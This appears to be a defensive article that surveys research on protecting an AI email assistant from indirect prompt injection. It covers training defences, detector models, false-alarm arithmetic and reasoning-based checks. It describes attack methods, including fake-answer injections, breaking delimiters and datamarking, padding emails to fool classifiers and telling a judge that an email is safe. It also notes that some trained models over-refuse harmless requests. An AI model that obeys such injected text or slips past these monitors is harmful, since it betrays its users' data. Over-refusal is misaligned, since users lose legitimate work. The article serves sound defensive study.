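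Delimiting, datamarking and encoding are forms of spotlighting, a method introduced by Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each form, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model never to obey marked text. The team generated 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. An attack succeeded if the model did so. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, about 60% of attacks succeeded without a defence. A warning barely changed that rate, delimiters halved it, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and Base64 encoding cut it to 0.0%. When the same model answered questions about the documents, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with Base64.

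Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it displaced the task entirely. The false Gemini warning came at the end of an otherwise normal summary, so it would probably have counted as a failure. Hines and colleagues say a looser count showed the same trends.

Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language benchmarks. Base64 encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes, though GPT-4 handled most tasks. The team therefore recommends encoding only for the most capable models, and only after the operator has tested it on their own task. An operator of the mailbox assistant would want to check amounts and account numbers in particular.

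An attacker who knows the system prompt can defeat delimiters by including the closing symbol in the email. Datamarking that replaces spaces with a marker leaves an instruction written without spaces unmarked. The attacker can also defeat a simple letter-substitution cipher by writing the email so that the cipher turns it into a plain instruction. Hines and colleagues suggest generating a new random marker for each request and inserting it at random points. If the marker has $k$ characters from a set of $N$, the attacker's chance of guessing it is $1/N^k$, or one in 24.3 million for five characters from a set of 30. This only stops the attacker from forging the marker, and the model may still follow an instruction that is correctly marked.

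Nobody is sure why spotlighting works, including Hines and colleagues, who suggest that marking may move the untrusted text into a different region of the model's internal representations. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body, which would turn the supplier's line into `Please s^end me t^he March^ invoice^.` The team's experiments indicated that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, while mostly preserving the quality of summaries. They expected it to work poorly in some languages. If Google is right, the marks work more by garbling certain wordings than by helping the model identify where text came from, and an attacker might find a wording that survives.

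*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compared sandwiching with other prompting methods on Llama-7B, a small Meta model. It used 208 tasks that each came with a text to work on, and put an injection at the end of each text. The injection imitated a finished answer and then opened a new request in the format of a genuine one. It succeeded in 96% of tasks without a defence, 85% with delimiters, 83% with a warning, 48% with a worked example of the right behaviour in the prompt, and 39% with sandwiching. Sandwiching probably works better partly because the user's task is then the last request the model reads. There is little reason to omit the reminder, since it adds only a few tokens per email and leaves the email intact, but it does not reliably stop the attack.

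Worked examples looked better in the Microsoft tests, where they lowered the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 5%. Hines and colleagues distrusted that result because the examples resembled the attacks in the test. The same doubt applies to training, which can use thousands of examples instead of one or two.

### Training on injected examples

StruQ, short for structured queries, is designed to give a language model something like SQL's separate parameters. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately, and software in front of the model joins them with reserved delimiters. These are special tokens that mark where the instruction, the data and the answer begin, and ordinary text cannot produce them. A filter deletes any string in the data that would turn into one of these tokens, and repeats the search until it finds none, because deleting one string can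 join the pieces of another.

The delimiters do little until the model has learned to treat the two parts differently. Chen and colleagues began with a public dataset of instructions and good answers, many of which came with a text to work on. They left half the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they appended an instruction from another, randomly chosen example to the text, and in the remaining quarter they put a fake answer and imitation delimiters before the appended instruction. Examples with no text did not change. They always trained the model to answer the original instruction. If the task was to summarise an email about an invoice and the email ended with a request for the capital of Peru, the model learned to produce the summary. Since the genuine and injected instructions came from the same dataset, the model could not tell them apart by subject or style and had to learn from their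 position.

On the same 208 tasks, the success rate of every hand-written attack fell to 2% or less on both Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. To measure usefulness, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older reference model. Llama's win rate went from 67.2% before the training to 67.6% after it, and Mistral's went from 80.0% to 78.7%.

Automated attacks did much better. In one, a second language model wrote an injection for each task and revised it over about 100 queries. This attack still succeeded in 9% of tasks on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Another, GCG, searched for an effective string using the model's gradients, which show how changing a token would affect the output. It succeeded in 58% of tasks on Llama and 56% on Mistral. GCG needs access to the weights and some 256,000 queries per task, so a stranger could hardly run it against a commercial model behind the mailbox assistant.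 The first attack is more worrying because it needs so few queries. Chen and colleagues noticed that 68% of its injections were closely related to the task, whereas the injections used in training were unrelated to their tasks.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from an overlapping team, attributes part of the weakness to StruQ's training, which makes the right answer more likely but never shows the model a wrong one. A language model can produce a vast number of different answers, so raising the probability of one has little effect on the probability of any other particular answer, such as the one the attacker wants.

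SecAlign therefore uses preference training, in which each example has an input $x$ containing an injection, a desirable answer $y_w$ to the real instruction and an undesirable answer $y_l$ to the injected one. The undesirable answer costs nothing to produce, since the dataset already contains a good answer to the instruction that the team borrowed for the injection. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]}\right), \qquad g(y) = \ln p(y) - \ln p_0(y)$$

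where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to input $x$, and $p_0(y)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy from before the training. The gain $g(y)$ is positive if training has made an answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely, and $\beta$, here 0.1, sets how strongly a gain counts. In words, the model should become more inclined than it was to answer the real instruction, relative to the injected one. At the start both gains are 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training leaves the desirable answer as likely as before and makes the undesirable one a thousand times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.41. The comparison with the frozen copy discourages training from changing the model more than it has to. A simpler formula that only subtracts one log probability from the other tends to produce incoherent text.

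Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on the same 208 tasks and ran the automated attacks against the models after their defensive training. The table gives the success rate of the strongest automated attack on two small models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions.

| Defence | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
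| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

Hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign, and it didn't reduce either model's usefulness on the GPT-4 comparison, while StruQ lowered the Llama model's score by about 4.5 points. These results are striking because SecAlign was trained only on simple injections. However, each task was a single request, and the attacker's goal was to make the answer begin with a fixed word, which is very different from attacking an agent that searches old mail and sends replies. Other researchers later designed attacks specifically to break this kind of training, including those in *May I have your Attention?* (2025).

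*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapts the method for agents with two changes to the training data. It varies the position of the injection, because a model trained only on injections at the end of a text might learn to ignore the end. It also uses the original model's own answers as the desirable and undesirable examples, so that the model does not pick up the style of someone else's dataset. Both changes aim to preserve the model's other behaviour, and the finished model takes no longer to run. The SecAlign team used the adapted method to train an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, which it claims resists injection better than existing industry solutions, especially in agents.

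### Ranking instructions by their source

StruQ and SecAlign sort text into instructions and data. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy has more levels, because a commercial model takes instructions from both a developer and a user. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the system prompt highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output, and tool results. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher ones. For example, if a developer sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should speak Spanish.

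The training data therefore needs examples of both agreeing and conflicting instructions. For agreement, the team had a model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, then split each request into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The target was the answer to the whole request. For conflict, the target was the answer the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. In summarising and similar tasks, the team treated every instruction in the text as a conflict. They generated target answers by adding a strict warning to the prompt, discarded the cases in which the injection still worked, and trained the model on the rest with the warning removed.

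OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write injections for web pages, rewarding it when it confused the model under attack. The defending model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, learned to give the answer it would have given without the injection, first by imitating target answers and then through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Wallace and colleagues compared the result with the same model trained without the hierarchy examples. Robustness rose on all their main tests, by up to 63% on one in which users tried to extract the system prompt. It also rose on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections in the results of tools other than a browser. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt was much less effective than training on it. The trained model kept its general capabilities but more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. The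 team still expected powerful attacks to succeed.

Later models learn some of the hierarchy even without such examples. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), developers now train models on many recorded conversations in which the model nearly always obeys the system prompt, which reinforces the same ranking. As a result, the label on a piece of text matters more, and the model gives privileged treatment to any text that arrives under a privileged label, regardless of who wrote it.

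### Attacks generated inside the training loop

A model trained on a collection of known attacks can learn to recognise those attacks rather than prompt injection in general. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had hierarchy training, resisted only 5.2% of direct injections of a new kind, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that attacks from human testers, ordinary models or real incidents are too few, so a model soon overfits to their patterns and an adaptive attacker can still get through.

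OpenAI's answer is to train an attacker and its targets together. It had already used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against its browser agent, while conceding that prompt injection would remain an open challenge, in OpenAI's words, for years. GPT-Red is a much larger version. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. One round goes as follows:

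1. The training software picks an ordinary agent task, a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending out private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defending model, sees what the defender did and revises the draft.
3. Automatic checks reject the final attack if it changes anything a real attacker could not, and GPT-Red then earns nothing.
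4. The software inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the original task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and the next round begins.

Without a reward for finishing the task, a defender could do well by refusing everything. GPT-Red also has to face many different defenders, because in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

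OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, and it keeps GPT-Red internal. It used earlier versions the same way for previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Other developers also train their models against attacks; Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example.

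The best evidence that training against a learning attacker makes a model more robust comes from a controlled experiment OpenAI ran on a smaller model. It trained one group of defenders against a fixed attacker, a second against a fixed attacker that could revise its attempts, and a third against an attacker that learned during training. The third group improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct injections it had not trained on.

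The results for GPT-5.6 are harder to interpret. When OpenAI recreated a 2025 public competition in indirect injection, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, which also resisted every recorded human attack from that competition and 95.9% of the attacks that imitate its reasoning. Its resistance was lower, from just over 50% to 89%, when OpenAI tested it on GPT-Red's strongest attacks and on types of task kept out of the training.

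That last range is the best evidence about generalisation, although OpenAI chose those attacks for their difficulty. They also came from the attacker whose weaker attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. The human attacks came from elsewhere, but people wrote them in 2025 against older models. The results therefore give good support for the claim that self-play prepares a model for variations on attacks GPT-Red can find, but much less for attacks it would not find. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. In training, GPT-Red could also alter only one tool result or a small set of files per task, and it had relatively little practice with images or with attacks spread over several turns. A series of emails to the mailbox assistant, each harmless alone, may fall outside that training.

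OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities did not suffer and its resistance did not come from refusing legitimate requests. The mailbox assistant mostly faces indirect injection, which succeeded more often than direct injection in OpenAI's figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77% of indirect attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.05% of direct ones.

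### What a deployer can choose

An operator who rents a commercial model cannot retrain it and has to accept its developer's ranking of sources. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), from the software vendor Red Hat, objects that the people who build an application know best which of its data to trust. One search by the mailbox assistant may return a message from the payroll department and another from a stranger, and both then have the lowest rank. Researchers are still working on finer rankings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels and notes that no published recipe had gone beyond three or four.

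Red Hat prefers a design called ASIDE, in which the application labels each token as instruction or data and the model rotates the vectors of the data tokens by a fixed amount. The word "send" then has a different vector in an email than in a user's request, which removes the overlap in the lookup table that Pant and colleagues described. The model needs extra fine-tuning to use the difference, so only an operator with access to the weights can adopt ASIDE. Such an operator could also run a SecAlign model, but must use the exact prompt format from its training, or the model's performance may drop unpredictably.

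With a rented model, the operator's most important choice is where in the model's input to put the email. If the software pastes it into the user's message, the attacker's text gets the same priority as the user's instructions. The software should instead pass the email as a tool result, after filtering out any strings that imitate the markers between roles. The operator can also add sandwiching and datamarking if a trial on the organisation's own mail shows that they don't reduce accuracy. The operator should repeat the trial whenever the developer updates the model, since a new version may respond differently to the same prompt.

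A model trained to disregard instructions in tool results may summarise a colleague's email when the user has told it to do what the email asks. Staff will notice this failure quickly and may get into the habit of copying the email into their own request, which gives its text the same authority as the user's instructions and undoes the protection.

The opposite failure, obeying an embedded instruction, is easy to miss because the only trace may be an extra sentence in a summary or a search that no user asked for. The operator can look for these traces by comparing the log of tool calls with users' requests. The operator can also send the assistant test emails containing harmless embedded instructions and count how often it obeys them. A rise in that count after an update would show that the update had weakened the model's resistance, but a count of zero would only show that the model resisted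 the instructions in those emails.

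## Adding a second model to detect injections

An operator who does not trust the acting model to ignore instructions in an email can have a second model look for them. This detector may read each email before the acting model does, or examine each tool call before the software runs it. There are five main kinds of detector.

| Detector | What it reads | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | The untrusted text | A score for how much the text resembles an attack |
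| Large model as judge | The untrusted text, or the user's request and the agent's actions | A written verdict, often with reasons |
| Known-answer test | A secret string followed by the untrusted text | The secret string if the text is clean, otherwise something else |
| Second run of the agent | The same tool results without the user's request | Tool calls to compare with those of the real run |
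| Attention signal | The model's internal activity as it reads | A score for how much the user's instruction still counts |

All five are model-side checks.

### Small classifiers

A classifier scores a passage, and software flags the passage if the score passes a threshold. Developers build one by fine-tuning a small language model on labelled attacks and harmless text. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's PromptGuard 2, which has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The larger one scores 512 tokens in about 92 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, so a single chip could score 100,000 short emails in under three hours. The security company Protect AI publishes a similar classifier. Google's Model Armor and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails offer screening as a cloud service, so customers don't have to run the model themselves.

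Meta designed the first PromptGuard to catch any attempt to redirect a model. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted, so Meta limited the second version to explicit tricks, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions or imitating its internal markers. The EchoLeak email used no such trick. A polite request to forward an old contract is also outside PromptGuard 2's scope, even if the mailbox assistant would obey it.

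Classifiers can also wrongly flag harmless text because of single words. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that Protect AI's classifier and the first PromptGuard had learned to associate words such as "ignore" with malicious prompts, though such words are common in office messages like "please ignore my previous email". The paper introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing such words, and a classifier, since renamed PIGuard, designed to avoid this shortcut. The problem persists in tests reported by *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), where the Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.77% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. ShieldGemma flagged none, but a detector that rarely flags anything could get the same result.

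### A large model as judge

A larger model can follow written criteria and weigh the context. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a judge that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, runs in front of public service chatbots. The judge fills in a form in which it sets aside any fictional or academic framing, categorises the remaining request, rates the possible harm and drafts a verdict. It must then argue against the draft before giving a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. Software converts the verdict and confidence level into one of six scores, from 0.0 for confidently safe to 1.0 for confidently an attack.

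Le and colleagues tested several detectors on 770 harmless prompts from real chatbots and 159 attacks that GPT-4o had generated and refined. They reported precision (the share of flagged prompts that were attacks) and recall (the share of attacks flagged). Readers can use these to calculate the false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts flagged).

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Time per prompt |
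|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 15.7% | 4.8% | 0.04 s |
| Protect AI | 39.6% | 17.3% | 0.04 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge (in use at GovTech) | 86.8% | 3.9% | 1.5 s |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 78.6% | 0.4% | 4.0 s |

The judges did much better, but the test suited them because its attacks relied on invented emergencies, fictional framing and role play, which PromptGuard 2 does not target. The figures for Amazon's service imply that it flagged nearly every harmless prompt and missed most of the attacks. That is worse than guessing and looks like a fault in the set-up.

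The operator of the mailbox assistant also could not use GovTech's criteria unchanged, because they treat operational commands, such as a request to format a table, as legitimate no matter how assertive the wording is. This makes sense for text typed by a chatbot's own user. But an instruction in a stranger's email to forward last month's invoices is also an operational command, so the judge would probably pass it.

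In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) tried to reduce false alarms by splitting the work among three copies of a model. One argues that the text is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third reads both arguments and decides. They compared this setup with a single judge on 5,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant, and on most of NotInject.

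| Model | Injections caught: single judge | Injections caught: court | Harmless prompts passed: single judge | Harmless prompts passed: court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 58.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 90.6% | 94.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

The court raised fewer false alarms with Gemma and Llama but missed many more attacks. The choice of model mattered more than the procedure. All three models are small enough to run on a local computer, and the attacks were static.

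A judge can also check the agent's behaviour instead of the email. Meta's AlignmentCheck receives the user's request, the agent's steps so far and its next proposed action, and assesses whether that action serves the request. If a user asked for a summary and the agent proposes to search for contracts, AlignmentCheck can flag the search even if the email looked innocent. On Meta's own benchmark, the best model in this role caught over 83% of hijacked actions and wrongly flagged 2.5% of legitimate ones. Smaller models raised far more false alarms.

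### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test uses a model's tendency to obey injections to detect them. Software asks a detection model to repeat a random secret string and ignore the text that follows, which is the email being tested. If the string is missing from the reply, the model probably followed an instruction in the email. Otherwise, the email presumably contained nothing that diverted the model.

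An ordinary model is not ideal as the detector because it may resist an injection that the acting model would obey. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore fine-tunes the detection model to be easier to hijack. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, an optimisation procedure rewrites injections so that the detection model still repeats the secret string while the acting model does what the attacker wants. In the second, training adjusts the detection model so that these injections divert it but clean text does not. The attacker may know everything about the detector except the string, which changes each time.

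Liu and colleagues report that DataSentinel had a false positive rate close to zero and a miss rate of at most 7% on nine existing attacks. The untrained version of the test wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts on one task and missed up to 21% of attacks that other researchers had produced by optimisation. An operator would still want to try DataSentinel on real mail, since a model trained to be easily diverted might also act on a colleague's request to confirm a meeting.

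The method is weaker when the attacker wants the assistant to do its usual task badly. For example, an email can mislead a summariser with false statements alone. The detection model then has no instruction to obey, so it repeats the string. Liu and colleagues found DataSentinel less effective in such cases, where the injected task is the same as the user's.

### Running the agent twice

If an email has hijacked the assistant, the assistant's next action depends on the email and hardly at all on the user's request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by running the assistant a second time on the same tool results. The second run replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. Clean content should produce no tool calls in this run. If a call proposed in the original run closely resembles one from the second run,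 the software blocks it.

Suppose a user of the mailbox assistant asks what a supplier wrote, and the supplier's email contains an instruction to send a contract to a stranger. In the second run, the assistant tries to send the contract. If it also tries in the real run, the two calls match. MELON turns each call into a short description, converts the descriptions into embeddings and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients, because the wording may vary. It keeps every call from the second run, because in the real run the assistant may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's.

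With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed without an attack from 80.4% to 68.0%. The extra run roughly doubles the cost of using the model.

MELON wrongly stopped 9.3% of clean tasks, while a small classifier wrongly stopped 61.9%. GPT-4o as judge stopped none, but it let through at least a fifth of the attacks. All nine of MELON's false alarms came from tasks in which the user told the agent to follow outside instructions, for example to do everything on an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues call these genuine security risks. They have a point, but staff will ask a mailbox assistant to do what a colleague's email says, and MELON cannot distinguish that from a hijacking.

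Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models. In 73% of them, the attacker reached the goal through the text of the answer, without a tool call. A false security warning in a summary would get through the same way.

### Signals from inside the model

To compute its next token, a model weighs the earlier tokens using many small components called attention heads. Each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the text so far. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, noticed that during a successful injection, certain heads shift weight from the user's instruction to the injected one. They identify these heads in advance using 30 harmless sentences, with and without a crude injection added. For each new input they compute

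$$\text{focus} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} A_h$$

where $H$ is the set of chosen heads and $A_h$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on the instruction when the model is about to answer. A low focus score means that something has distracted the model. The measurement needs no extra run, but it does need access to the model's internals, which developers of commercial models don't give their customers.

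Hung and colleagues claimed that heads chosen once would work on other kinds of data. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested this claim on five small models using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean input. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Attention Tracker averaged 0.97 on short prompts, 0.89 on attacks from LLMail-Inject and 0.57 on AgentDojo.

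The AgentDojo result comes from only 51 samples, but it has a plausible explanation. Agents read long, structured tool results, and in one model 42% of the heads paid more attention to the user's instruction during an attack. Attention Tracker discards such heads. A revised method that uses all the heads scored 0.94 when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on other AgentDojo samples, but no more than 0.65 when they trained it on different data. The operator of the mailbox assistant would therefore need labelled attacks from a similar mailbox. The email result of 0.89 may also be too high, because a language model produced the clean emails by removing the injections from attack emails.

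### A thousand false alarms a day

The mailbox assistant receives 99,990 clean emails and 10 injected ones each day. A detector that catches 95% of injections will flag 9.5 of the ten on average. If its false positive rate is 1%, it will also flag about 1,000 clean emails. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be genuine, and an analyst who spends a minute on each will need about 17 hours to review a day's alarms. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 100 false alarms, and about one alarm in twelve is genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean email in 10,500.

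This problem often doesn't show up in test results because attacks make up a much larger share of test sets than of real mail. On GovTech's test, where 17% of the prompts were attacks, 82% of the deployed judge's alarms were correct. With the same error rates in the mailbox, the judge would raise about 3,900 false alarms a day and fewer than nine correct ones, so only 0.2% of its alarms would be correct.

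An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more attacks. The table shows the trade-off for a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of injections at a 1% false positive rate. The scores of clean and injected emails are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Injections caught a day | Injections missed a month | Share of alarms that are genuine |
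|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 9.9 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 15 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.1 | 57 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 6.0 | 120 | 38% |

No threshold on this detector can catch 95% of injections with only 100 false alarms a day, so meeting that target would take a better detector. Real scores rarely follow bell curves, so an operator should plot the same trade-off using the organisation's own mail. GovTech's judge has only six possible scores, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold.

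AUROC is a poor guide to a detector's performance at low false positive rates. On Meta's English test, the first PromptGuard and the larger PromptGuard 2 had nearly the same AUROC, at 0.987 and 0.98. When Meta set both thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%. A buyer should ask a vendor what share of attacks the detector catches at a false positive rate the organisation can tolerate.

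### Attacking the detector through the email

A detector has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to use that text to influence the verdict. The most direct way is to address a judge and tell it that the email is safe, as the sender of the fake Booking.com invoice did. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that an injection could manipulate AlignmentCheck as well as the agent. They therefore show AlignmentCheck only the agent's reasoning and actions, not the tool results, but an agent's reasoning often repeats what the agent has just read.

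They also suggest having PromptGuard scan whatever AlignmentCheck will read. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) evaluates similar arrangements, in which a detector blocks suspicious text before it reaches a judge. The extra detector may stop crude attempts, but it also reads the attacker's text and can make mistakes.

Small classifiers are less vulnerable to injected instructions than models that generate text. *GuardNet* (2026) points out that its classifier only maps an input to a label, so an instruction in the input has little behavior to redirect. But an attacker can still mislead a classifier by changing the features it bases its score on.

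In May 2026, Sublime Security reported phishing emails with invisible padding that appear to be an attempt at this. An engineer at the company told IT Brew that it had not seen the method succeed. The padding gives no instructions, so it is not strictly prompt injection. Le and colleagues describe classifiers that compress a text of any length into a single vector before judging it. Padding may work on these because a long harmless passage could outweigh a short malicious one.

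An operator can strip invisible text before scoring an email, or cut the email into pieces and score them separately so that padding cannot dilute the injected text. Scoring pieces separately raises the chance of a false alarm, however. If each piece of a clean email has an independent 1% chance of triggering one, an email in ten pieces has a chance of nearly 10%. If the classifier is published, an attacker may also be able to run it privately and revise an email until it passes.

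### When a second detector helps

If one detector can be fooled, it is natural to add another. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of injections. The chance that both miss the same one is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses, given that } A \text{ missed}).$$

If the two detectors' misses are independent, the second misses 5% of the injections that the first missed, so together they miss 0.25%, or one injection every 40 days in the mailbox assistant's case. But an email that fools one detector is often hard for the other to catch too, perhaps because it is politely worded or because both developers trained on the same public attacks. If the second detector misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 2.5%, or one injection every four days.

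Meta's LlamaFirewall combines PromptGuard 2, which reads the user's messages and the tool results, with AlignmentCheck, which reads the agent's steps. Chennabasappa and colleagues applied them to recorded runs of ten models on AgentDojo.

| Configuration | Attack success rate (share of attack runs) | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
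| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard 2 alone missed 43% of the attacks that had succeeded, and AlignmentCheck alone missed 16%. If those misses had been independent, the combination would have missed 7%, for an attack success rate of about 1.2%. The measured rate was 1.75%, so the two detectors' misses overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict, even though the detectors examine different things. The combination was still clearly better than either detector alone.

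The attacks all used the same template, and nobody revised them to get past LlamaFirewall. An alarm at any point in a run counted as a successful defence, so the 1.75% may exclude runs in which the alarm came after the harmful action, as happened with Manus.

Detectors that do the same job add less. Le and colleagues combined the scores of up to four judges, using the weights that worked best on part of their data. The best pair was only modestly better than its better member, and every group of four did worse than the best three of its members. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a better result for a set of dissimilar detectors. One of them looks for sudden changes in writing style and ignores short texts, so attacks written to be short reduced its detection rate from 100% to 0%. The full set caught all 20 of those attacks. However, Munirathinam was testing his own software,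 and he aimed the attacks only at that one detector.

Adding a second detector can also increase false alarms. If the mailbox assistant holds back an email whenever either of two detectors flags it, and each has an independent 1% false positive rate, it will hold back about 2,000 clean emails a day. Requiring both to agree would reduce this to about ten, but an attacker would then have to fool only one of them.

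### What a detector is still good for

These objections are reasons not to rely on a detector alone, but a detector can still be worth having. Many attackers use obvious attacks, and detectors that need little compute stop a good share of these. The 22-million-parameter PromptGuard 2 prevented 41% of the successful attacks in the AgentDojo recordings without reducing the number of completed tasks. In Munirathinam's tests, even pattern matching, which uses no model, caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the target model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect ones.

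A detector also produces alerts, and after a genuine one the operator can search the archive for the sender's other emails and for copies of the same text. Munirathinam's software makes similar use of near misses. It lowers the threshold for a source after ten suspicious inputs from that source fall just short of it. An attacker can change addresses, but that takes some effort. The Sublime engineer advised treating detection by language models as one security layer among several, and a consultant quoted by IT Brew suggested adding user reports and human review of the most suspicious emails.

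The operator can tolerate a 1% false positive rate if a flag has mild consequences. The assistant could, for example, decline to summarise a flagged email and leave it for the recipient to read, while an analyst reviews only the few dozen emails with the highest scores. Between them, staff across the organisation would then have to read about 1,000 harmless emails a day without a summary. An unflagged email should get no extra trust, since even a detector that catches 95% of injections would miss about 15 a month.

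## Relying on the model to reason before it acts

The model acting on an email knows what the user asked for, which a detector often doesn't. Many current models also generate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This reasoning, which some developers call extended thinking, is text that serves as working notes, and users often never see it. When a stranger's email tells the mailbox assistant to forward a contract, the assistant can note in its reasoning that the user asked only for a summary and that the instruction came from the email. It should then report the instruction instead of obeying it.

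### The case for deliberation

A model's reasoning becomes part of the text it continues. Once the model has written that an instruction came from an email and is unrelated to the user's request, it is less likely to make a tool call that carries out the instruction. Reasoning also gives the model a chance to drop a bad plan before acting on it.

Researchers first used written-out reasoning to improve models' arithmetic and logic. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, traces its use as a safety measure to Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own output and rejects harmful instructions. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through written safety specifications before it answers (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*). An OpenAI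 study of January 2025 found that models often resisted attacks better when they spent more computation on each answer, but that in some cases more computation did not help.

Written specifications help less when an injected request is wrong only because of its source, so the model has to work out whose request it is as it reasons. Reasoning is also a model-side check, because the model reasons after reading the email and the attacker's text can influence the reasoning that is supposed to judge it.

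### Switching reasoning on and off

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, gives attack success rates for three Claude models with and without reasoning. These rates are for the models without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. In the browser test, professional testers wrote attacks for 129 simulated environments, and ordinary code checked whether each attack worked. In the other two tests, an automated attacker targeted models that were writing code or operating a graphical interface. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

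| Test | Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 17.8% (60) |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11) | 4.30% (15) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9) | 1.01% (7) |
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 17.44% (38) |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.41% (8) |
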